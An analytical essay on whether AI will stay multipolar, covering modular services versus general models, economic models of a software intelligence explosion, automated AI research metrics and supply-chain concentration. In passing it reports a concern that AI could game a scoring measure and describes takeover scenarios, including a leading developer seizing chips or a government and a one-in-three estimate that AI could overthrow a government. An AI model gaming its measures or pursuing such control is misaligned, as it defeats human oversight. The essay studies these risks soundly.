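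Even if the services stay separate, an overseer has to combine them for unfamiliar tasks. Ngo expected this overseer to need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. Drexler could also divide the overseer into services, but together they would have to perform about as well as a single planner.

Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked why people wouldn't assemble an AGI from services as soon as they could. Shah answered that, in Drexler's view, an AGI would add little to what the services could already do. The disagreement is therefore about whether a unified system would be more capable than separate services.

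Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, was undecided. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), he wrote that modularity usually makes software easier to develop but seems less important in machine learning, where systems often relearn what they could have got from another component. He also noted that real products combine machine learning with much ordinary software, which still benefits from modularity.

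McCluskey proposed testing Drexler's view by counting the separately trained machine learning modules in a self-driving car. There should be more than ten if Drexler was generally right, and fewer if he was wrong about modularity. McCluskey did a quick search and found no clear answer. The test is a good attempt to make the dispute concrete, but it wouldn't detect whether a car's many modules all began as copies of one general model.

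### Make or buy

Hanson replied to these critics in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). He distinguished the lumpiness of innovation, which he had debated with Yudkowsky, from the lumpiness of tasks. A task is lumpy if dividing it among several services would make it much less efficient. Shah and Ngo expect AI tasks to form very large lumps.

Hanson compared this to the old prediction, associated with Marx and Engels, that unregulated capitalism would end with a few giant firms running everything. Economists who study firm size often ask whether a company should make something itself or buy it. Making it tends to be better when the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Otherwise, smaller, separate firms tend to be more efficient. Most scholars therefore don't expect unregulated firms to become huge, and Hanson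 saw no reason to expect AI systems to be so different.

He also thought people exaggerated how unstructured machine learning systems were. Even the best systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and he expected systems of much larger scope to need more.

Hanson's question is useful because it replaces a general preference for unity or modularity with a comparison of costs, and the answer could plausibly vary between jobs. But his argument has two weaknesses.

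Firms are limited in size partly because managers can supervise only so many people and information gets lost as it passes through layers of staff. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can exchange information very quickly, may all be copies of one model, and can report directly to a single coordinator. This makes it cheaper to keep work inside one organisation. AI should also make it cheaper to find suppliers and write contracts, which favours buying work from other firms. The overall effect is therefore uncertain, but the historical limits on firm size may no longer apply.

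Second, firms and technical systems have different boundaries. A firm can run thousands of narrow programs or buy services from a general model that thousands of other independent firms also use. Suppose training a specialist costs $10 million and training a general model costs $500 million. If they perform equally well, the general model is cheaper to train once it replaces more than 50 specialists, even if every customer is a separate small business. Hanson's argument therefore supports a future with many firms more strongly than it supports one with many separately trained AIs.

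### What general models and agent teams show

By 2026, the most capable models had taken over many jobs that once had their own software. Translation, Drexler's example of a specialised service, is now one of their many abilities. Shah and Ngo have been mostly right about how developers would build AI.

People still use these models much as Drexler described, however, giving them bounded tasks and connecting them to other software. Specialisation also happens inside the models. In mixture-of-experts networks, which Drexler mentioned, a learned router activates only some parts of the network for each input. This can increase a network's capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little extra computation. The division of labour he expected between services can therefore exist within a single trained model, where outsiders cannot buy or replace individual parts.

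Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a theoretical case for keeping specialists separate. They suppose that the world contains K distinct kinds of task. Each has at most d dimensions (roughly, the number of features that matter), while all the data together have D. If N is the number of training examples, they estimate that

error of routed specialists ÷ error of one general model ≈ K × N^(1/D − 1/d)

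Because D is larger than d, the ratio falls as N grows. With K = 10, d = 5 and D = 20, the specialists make about 26% more errors than the general model at a million examples, the same number at roughly 4.6 million, and about 55% fewer at a billion.

These results generously assume that the tasks are perfectly separable, the router makes almost no mistakes, and the general model doesn't learn that the data have any structure. Real general models benefit from overlap between tasks, and Ngo's argument relies on that benefit. The formula gives the conditions under which specialists would win, but it doesn't show that real AI tasks meet them.

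How much a team of agents helps depends on how easily the job divides. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check should be unusually easy to divide. Once an agent has stated an intermediate result precisely and the computer has accepted its proof, any other agent can use the result without knowing how the proof works. In Hanson's terms, each result is easy to write a contract for and to inspect on delivery. The agents that rewrote Bun had a similar advantage because tests could check their work. Ngo's essay had no such check, and much office work probably falls somewhere in between.

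The success of a team of agents on a large job like Bun doesn't show that a team is better than one agent with the same computing budget. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a team did 90% better than a single agent on the company's internal research test, but such teams used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chat. On a related test of web browsing, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance by itself.

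Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) by giving single agents and teams the same tools and similar token budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Teams also helped less, or made results worse, once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks.

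So Tomašev and colleagues chose a favourable example in the financial report, and Ngo was right about tasks that don't divide well. The 45% figure comes from 2025 models and may not hold for later ones. But if the pattern continues, fewer tasks will need a team as models improve, and people will use teams mainly for jobs too large for one agent to finish in time.

### Many agents, few controllers

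Many agents can still have a single owner. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may be copies of one base model, which they consider an advantage because copies are less likely to work against each other. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence. By its calculation, if effective compute (hardware adjusted for better algorithms) keeps growing tenfold a year, then for every copy developers can run today, they could run more copies in ten years than there are people in the world. One developer could then have billions of workers without involving any independent firm.

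The number of technical systems and the number of controllers can vary separately:

| | One controller | Many controllers |
|---|---|---|
| **One general model** | A company keeps its model private and runs every copy | Thousands of firms download and run the same open-weight model |
| **Many specialised services** | One company owns a whole suite of services | Independent firms sell services to one another, as Drexler and Miller imagined |

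Hanson's scenario requires many parties to control AI, and it could hold whether the technology is many cooperating services or one general system. It would fail if everyone depended on one developer's private model, because that developer could change the model, raise the price or cut off access for all its customers.

Copies of one model are also likely to share its mistakes. Drexler's plan for safety relied on diverse, independent systems checking each other's work, and ten copies of the same model are a much weaker check than ten models with different training. A patchwork of models from several developers is less vulnerable to shared errors, and its users can move work to a rival if one developer changes its terms.

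## Whether automated AI research lets one developer pull away

Companies that are nearly level today might not stay level once AI does AI research. A developer's agents can already write training code, run experiments and filter data. The results go into the next model, which is better at research. More efficient software also needs less computing for each task, so the developer can run more copies of the new model on the same chips for the next round of research.

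A software intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop keeps speeding up AI progress without more chips. Hanson's scenario could still hold if many developers went through one together, but not if the first developer to automate its research gained so much that rivals a few months behind no longer mattered.

### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restates his side of the debate with Hanson. It examines what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, and he expected most of that return to come from better algorithms. Human brains are four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he called most of the differences between the species "almost certainly algorithmic" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). On this view, an AI could improve a great deal without new hardware, and the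 gains would compound in one place.

Hanson thought no single project could do all this for itself. In Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view, the AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy go through "a collective FOOM of self-improvement". A project would buy chips, electricity and tools from firms that were also becoming more productive, and sell them its own output. Both men expected an economy with machine intelligence to grow much faster than today's.

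They debated the question in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. The firm planned a new panel on it for October 2026, according to the *Noam Brown* episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel, 2026).

The AI industry of 2026 partly fits both Hanson's picture and Yudkowsky's. The unit that might improve itself is a company with a large staff, many thousands of chips and a growing number of agents. It depends on outside suppliers, as Hanson expected, but it can keep its best algorithms to itself, as Yudkowsky expected.

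### When the loop accelerates

Economists have a standard model of research that makes the argument more precise:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the research effort makes software improve 52% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find as software improves. At β = 0.5, each doubling of the software level cuts the rate of improvement by 29%.

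When people do the research, a developer has to keep hiring to stop progress from slowing. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of A also doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if the ratio λ/β exceeds 1. Below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows down despite the positive feedback. Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, treats AI as one case of the more general question of when positive feedback produces accelerating growth.

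The size of the ratio matters as well as whether it exceeds 1. The table below assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of software takes four months.

| λ/β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 91 years | 197 years |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 2 years 6 months |
| 3.6 | 8 days | 1 year 3 months |

At 1.2, progress accelerates, but the first thousandfold improvement comes only ten months sooner than it would at a steady pace. At 3.6, the last few doublings take weeks or days.

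When the ratio is above 1, the equation describes hyperbolic growth, which would produce infinite software in a finite time. That can't happen, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape long before then. They add that nobody knows where the bend will come for AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

### Estimates of the ratio

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2025 that the ratio could well be above 1, based on measurements of how much software had improved as research effort grew. These measurements vary a lot between fields. For example, researchers at Epoch AI had estimated a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which would mean no acceleration.

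In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden built a model of how fast and how large a software intelligence explosion might be. Its central estimate of the ratio is 1.2, and its range of 0.4 to 3.6 covers every row of the table above. The model also includes an immediate 2- to 32-fold jump in the pace of software progress when AI first takes over the research. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

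These probabilities are only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate them, which are largely judgement. Nobody has good records of research effort inside AI companies. The ratio could also fall as developers use up the easier ideas, or differ between language models and the older kinds of software that supplied much of the data.

Another difficulty is that holding chips fixed removes two of the three sources of growth in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly trends and round down: hardware gets 1.5 times better for its price, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. With only the algorithmic gains left, software progress would have to run a little over twice as fast as it does now to make up for the lost growth. Developers will presumably keep buying chips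 during an explosion, though, so they wouldn't lose all of the growth from hardware.

### Whether experiments hold research back

The equation counts only thinking as research effort, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas by training models. If a developer has ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each researcher gets less than a tenth as much compute for experiments as before, because the additional researchers run on chips too.

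The estimates are also uncertain because developers added researchers and compute together over the past decade, which makes it hard to know how much of the progress came from each. If both grew at the same rate and contributed equally, a ratio of 1.2 measured from that history would fall to 0.6 once only the number of researchers could grow.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, even unlimited researchers can speed up work on fixed chips only so much. When the two inputs matter equally to begin with,

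greatest possible speed-up = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

The limit is a factor of 2 at σ = 0.5, 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9. There is no limit at σ = 1 or above. People who disagree by a fairly small amount about σ can therefore disagree about whether to expect a modest gain or an explosion.

Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI and now at Google DeepMind, has long argued that compute would hold automated research back. Davidson replied in 2025 that a huge number of capable AI researchers would use chips much better than people do. They could think longer before each experiment, stop failing runs early and learn more from small models. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments. Davidson also pointed out that training runs had grown about as fast as developers' total compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments a developer could run had not risen much, but algorithms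 had kept improving.

Davidson's last point is a good reply to the claim that every important experiment has to be near the frontier. It is less convincing as evidence that compute doesn't matter, because compute for smaller experiments was growing quickly the whole time. The earlier results on Transformers also showed that some of the largest gains are hard to see in small models.

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in 2025, using data on four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model gave 2.58, which means researchers can readily replace compute. Another version, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the best models, gave about zero, which means researchers can't replace compute. Later that year, Whitfill and Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI that the debate needed experiments, since the existing data could support either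 side.

Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, discussed the question in November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over the software-only singularity, another term for a very large software intelligence explosion. He describes it as a loop that continues for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of compute and produces about ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher estimate. His median date for full automation is 2040.

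Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects this acceleration to remove AI's remaining weaknesses fairly quickly, such as how much data it needs to learn something.

Both men treat an explosion within three years as a serious possibility, and a 20% chance is not reassuring. Erdil's caution seems to fit the evidence on research returns better, because σ is so uncertain. But that uncertainty also means the evidence can't bring the probability close to zero.

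### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, gives the most detailed public figures on automated research. Of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 23% without human help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

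Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second result a 75% failure rate. That is a little harsh, because the 25% counts only tasks completed without human intervention, and some of the rest may have succeeded once a person stepped in.

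OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. This could bias the trend in either direction. They might hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, or learn to pick the tasks agents are good at.

The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. But the agents still needed help. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning was a minimal part of what agents produced. OpenAI expected its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expected compute to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks eased.

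The remaining tasks limit how much research can speed up. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.85 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, because the 46% applies only to tasks researchers chose to hand over.

EconoTimes also describes a survey in the November report, in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents. If compute and staff contribute equally to research and can partly replace each other, these answers imply that agents raise a team's output by roughly 20% to 30%. That is a large effect for such a new technology, but far below the several-fold speed-up that an explosion needs. The answers were hypothetical, however, and researchers may misjudge their own productivity.

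How soon agents take over the rest depends partly on whether computers can score the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) argues that AI research is unusually easy to score, for example by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He expects developers to eventually make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that most of the work is defining a measure that an AI can't game. OpenAI's results suggest there are other obstacles too, since agents usually couldn't write serving code unaided, even though a computer can measure its speed and test whether it works.

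Overall measures of progress also show no clear sign of the loop. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year, so progress sped up once and then held steady. METR's time horizons, by contrast, have been doubling at ever shorter intervals. A strong feedback loop should eventually make growth speed up on both measures.

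### From faster research to a wider lead

Faster progress widens the capability gap that a given lag produces. A developer four months ahead is 1.3 times as capable as its follower if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. To stay within a factor of 1.3 at the faster pace, the follower would have to cut its lag to ten days.

The ratio λ/β determines how far the leader pulls ahead. Suppose two developers follow the same path from the table above, but one starts four months after the other. The leader's software is twice as good as the follower's when the follower starts. By the time the leader has improved its software a thousandfold, it is 3.5 times as good as the follower's if the ratio is 1.2, and 68 times as good if the ratio is 3.6. So a ratio slightly above 1 wouldn't let a developer with a four-month lead pull away from its rivals, but a ratio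 near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range might.

Even a 68-fold lead could be temporary. If software then reached a limit, the follower would reach it four months later. To keep its advantage, the leader would need to use those months to do something its rivals couldn't undo, such as taking control of most new chips or of a government. This is why people who worry about a software intelligence explosion pay so much attention to what a developer could do with a short but overwhelming lead.

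The example also assumes that both developers have the same number of chips. With λ at 0.6, a developer with twice as many chips could run twice as many AI researchers and would improve its software 52% faster from the start. That developer might overtake its rival if it were behind, and if it were already ahead, its lead would grow whether measured in months or in capability.

### What could keep rivals close

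A rival that steals the leading developer's model weights gets that developer's capability all at once, however large the lead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks this could happen in the middle of an intelligence explosion. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he argues that developers should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence, and the developers could no longer slow down if their own models started to go wrong. He gives a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

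Christiano describes the theft as a danger, but it would also prevent the first developer from being the only one with such a system. The thief would still need enough chips to run it. Slower leaks would help rivals less than they do now. An employee who joins a rival three months after leaving brings ideas that are one doubling old if software doubles every three months, but three doublings old if it doubles every month.

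Anyone who buys access to a leading model, including its developer's rivals, can use it for AI research. In *Import AI 468*, Clark describes results on PostTrainBench, a test in which an AI agent has ten hours on one chip to improve an open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% by itself. Intology, a start-up, raised this to 44.7% with its own harness, above the 41.8% scored by the stronger Claude Fable 5.

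Rivals can use a leading developer's best models for their own research only while that developer sells them. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and a developer whose model greatly sped up AI research would have a commercial reason to withhold it too. Withholding it would do less to slow rivals that had their own automated researchers. If several developers build automated researchers within weeks of one another, they will all speed up.

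A chip shortage slows poorer rivals more than it slows the leader. On a version of PostTrainBench without the usual compute limit, Intology's system scored 51.6%, just above the human baseline of about 51%. It used more than 4,000 H100-hours, around 400 times what the standard test allows.

Some newer AI models may increase the advantage of having many chips. Early reasoning models stopped improving once they had used about as much compute on a task as they had during training. In Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), James Tillman argues that some newer models keep improving far beyond that point. A developer could then use thousands of times the normal amount of compute on one valuable problem, such as finding a more efficient training algorithm. Tillman expects developers to race for certain goals in this way. Outsiders would struggle to notice this, since they don't know how much compute a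 model used per task in training.

Research also competes with sales for chips. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. That is $600,000 a year over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. A developer that moves most of its chips to research loses income it needs for its next chips, and its customers may go to a rival.

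This is close to Hanson's old argument that any project has to trade with the rest of the world. It holds well over several years but is much weaker over a few months, because a company with cash or patient investors could turn customers away for that long if it expected to win everything afterwards.

A government could slow the leading developer, force it to share, or protect its lead. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI also wants the law to require developers to publish their progress towards automated research, which would at least let others see when one developer is pulling ahead.

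Rules about particular models may do little to slow a company's research. In August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its Astra model, after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59.2% within a week, but the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. To limit a developer's lead, a government would probably have to limit the developer's total research compute.

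However, governments may not want to limit the lead of their own companies. Clark summarises 23 proposals from the American think tank IFP on preparing for automated AI research. One group would extend the US lead over other countries, to give the government more time to manage the risks. These proposals could keep American developers level with one another while leaving foreign ones further behind.

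## Who holds control: chip owners, developers and states

A developer that pulled ahead through automated AI research would still need other companies' chips, and governments could still intervene. Control over AI is spread across at least five layers: chipmaking, chip ownership, model development, deployment and legal authority. Thousands of actors can share control of one layer while a single actor controls the layer beneath it, so counting the companies with good models isn't enough to show whether the world is multipolar.

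Chipmakers decide who gets new chips and in what order. Chip owners, mostly cloud companies, can rent to one developer instead of another, raise the rent, or keep the chips for their own models. Developers decide who may use a model, what it costs and what it refuses to do. The businesses and agencies that deploy models have less power individually, but they supply the developers' income and can often switch to a rival. Governments can license or forbid the activities of any of these groups within their borders, and can buy or seize their assets.

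These powers work at different speeds. A cloud company could shut down a developer's servers within minutes. A chipmaker's refusal to sell might take a year or more to matter, because the chips it has already delivered keep working. A developer can immediately cut off users of a closed model but can't recall open weights.

### Concentration along the supply chain

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of everyone in a market. With shares in per cent,

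HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a market with one firm scores 10,000 and a market with four equal firms scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal firms that would produce that score. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected this index for each stage of the AI supply chain, using data available in July 2026.

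| Stage | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19% (one firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
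| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC does most of the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply upstream, from models towards raw materials, and that it is worst where antitrust authorities have the least reach.

Part of this rise comes from a change of unit, because the index is calculated by country for minerals and by firm for models. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in Akimitsu's sample and American organisations released 68, so the index for models is at least 4,000 when calculated by country. The incomplete 2026 count, with only 23 models, gives 5,539, almost the same as for cobalt mining. The rise from models to chipmaking is more reliable because those figures are all calculated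 by firm.

The index for model use is probably too low as well. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and it misses most ChatGPT users and many large businesses because they deal with the developer directly. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July, but Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October finding that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

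How concentrated the AI processor market is depends on whether it includes chips that cloud companies design for their own use. Akimitsu gives one firm about 86% of the market, which puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration at 7,400 or more. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* includes Google's and Amazon's own designs, and gives Nvidia about 65.5% of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google is the only other large supplier, with 22%, and the index on those figures is about 4,800.

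A monopoly over a cheap input threatens the supply of chips far more than their price. If a material makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise adds only 0.9% to that cost, but the chip can't be made without the material. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023, banned sales to the United States in 2024, and suspended the ban in November 2025.

Such monopolies can also erode. Akimitsu found that, for every mineral with reported reserves, concentration is lowest in reserves and highest in refining. Other countries could therefore build refineries if they were willing to pay and wait, but nobody has found a comparably simple way to replace ASML.

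### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its newsletter put these shares at about two-thirds and 60%.

No public register of AI chips exists, so these figures are inferred. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI first estimates total sales from chip companies' revenue and average prices. It then divides Nvidia's chips among buyers using Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. It converts every chip to H100-equivalents by peak speed, which can differ from speed in real work. The total includes some chips that buyers have received but not yet installed.

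Companies often use AI chips that other companies own. Cloud providers own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it rents out around half of that or uses it to serve cloud customers, and much of the rest runs search and advertising.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore makes a separate estimate of how much compute these labs use. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converted this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and got a broadly similar answer by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by likely rental prices. Its estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are much rougher. Epoch concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory,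 Anthropic and xAI together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave revised estimates for the same five developers, totaling 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the 16 million in operation if chips take one quarter to install, but 51% of the 12 million in operation if they take two. The five developers' combined share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be under half.

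These data are enough to calculate the index for two layers. The ownership figures come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), a report on Epoch's estimates, and are based on an assumed world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Chip owner | Share of world compute | Squared | Developer | Share of the five developers' compute | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
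| Google | 25% | 625 | OpenAI | 28.4% | 809 |
| Microsoft | 17.5% | 306 | Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 668 |
| Amazon | 12.5% | 156 | Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 11.25% | 127 | Meta | 16.3% | 264 |
| Oracle | 5% | 25 | SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 101 |
| **HHI** | | **1,239** | | | **2,219** |

The ownership index leaves out the remaining 29% of chips. If none of their owners is larger than Oracle, including them would raise the index to at most 1,380, still below the agencies' threshold. The developers' index is above the threshold, but it leaves out Chinese developers and everyone else who uses AI chips. If it covered all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, the five developers would contribute only about 325 points. Which figure matters depends on how easily the chips now running advertising systems and smaller models could switch to frontier AI.

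Developers also rent computing power from their rivals. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit*, reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus listed commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud and $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Google could seriously harm Anthropic by withdrawing, but it would lose one of its largest customers, and Anthropic has spread its contracts over several suppliers. Control is therefore divided, but this could change quickly if a supplier decided its own model mattered more than the rental income.

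### Whether two developers will take most of the compute

Epoch's May article included a simple illustration of how control over compute could narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute. They quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, so their share grows by a third annually:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two companies' share of compute reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch rounds to about 80%. Everyone else's compute would grow by only 28% in the fifth year, compared with 175% in the first. In the sixth year, the formula would put the two companies' share above 100%, so their growth would have to slow before then.

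Epoch calls the calculation naive. The estimate of OpenAI's fourfold growth rests on two years of data, and spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the two companies had used up most of the existing supply, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if total investment more than doubled every year. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. If the other leading developers grew as fast, the available compute would run out sooner but be divided among more companies.

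The newest figures still point towards concentration. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, compared with Anthropic's fourfold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the world's AI compute at 2.6-fold over a year. If each company's compute grows as fast as its spending, Anthropic's share is rising by about 54% a year and OpenAI's by about 15%. The one-third used in the illustration lies between them. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, though, because newer chips provide more compute per dollar while chip rental prices have risen.

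Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the change to come sooner. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he says the two companies could control most of the world's usable compute towards the end of 2028. He estimates that they are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40–50% of what is added in 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so whoever gets the newest ones soon has a large share of total compute.

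Patel argues that the two companies can outbid everyone. A megawatt of computing capacity costs about $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. But he also describes what could stop them. To win 70–80% of new compute in 2028, they might have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell that much capacity. If safety concerns or regulation kept the two companies' best models off the market, their income per megawatt would fall towards that of their rivals.

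Nvidia has its own reasons to keep the market from narrowing to a few buyers. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, Patel argues that Nvidia's chief executive is funding smaller cloud companies "to engineer a multipolar world". Nvidia reported that growth in its data-centre sales in the quarter to January 2026 came mainly from customers outside the top five. Lack of money seems less likely to stop the largest developers soon. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing probably won't be the immediate obstacle.

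### Economies of scale and new entrants

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) why the market for large general models tends towards a few firms. One reason is economies of scale, which come from the large up-front cost of compute, data and talent. If two developers each spend $10 billion on a model, one with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, and one with ten million has to recover $1,000. Another reason is economies of scope, because one model can do many different jobs.

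Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, meaning that an early lead brings in customers and data that make the lead larger. They also worry that a company that owns several layers could favour itself, for example by keeping its best chips for its own models. They acknowledge that competition among the leading developers has been fierce so far.

The first counterargument is that prices are falling. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Customers gained most of the benefit, and a developer that stopped improving its model would soon have had little to sell. Open-weight models also let new companies enter the market without training a model. Patel describes how someone can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download the weights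 of a Kimi model and sell access through OpenRouter for more than the chips cost to rent.

New developers have also entered at the frontier. xAI began in 2023 and had around 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Within months of that, it was renting its first large data centre to Anthropic, which suggests buying chips is easier than earning enough from them. Falling prices make it cheap to offer last year's capability, but don't lower the cost of being first with next year's. Korinek and Vipra's argument therefore seems stronger for frontier development, and the case against it for deployment.

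### What states hold

The United States leads China by much more in chips than in models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. By one estimate, smugglers brought in more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2024, around a tenth of the official Chinese total. Even if the number were several times higher, China would still be far behind.

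The near-equal number of Chinese and American models is a poor measure of leadership, because most of the 164 models released in 2025 were far from the best. But the strongest Chinese models trail the leaders by months, even though China has a tiny share of the chips. A state can evidently remain competitive with much less compute, at least while its developers can learn from the leaders and concentrate on fewer projects.

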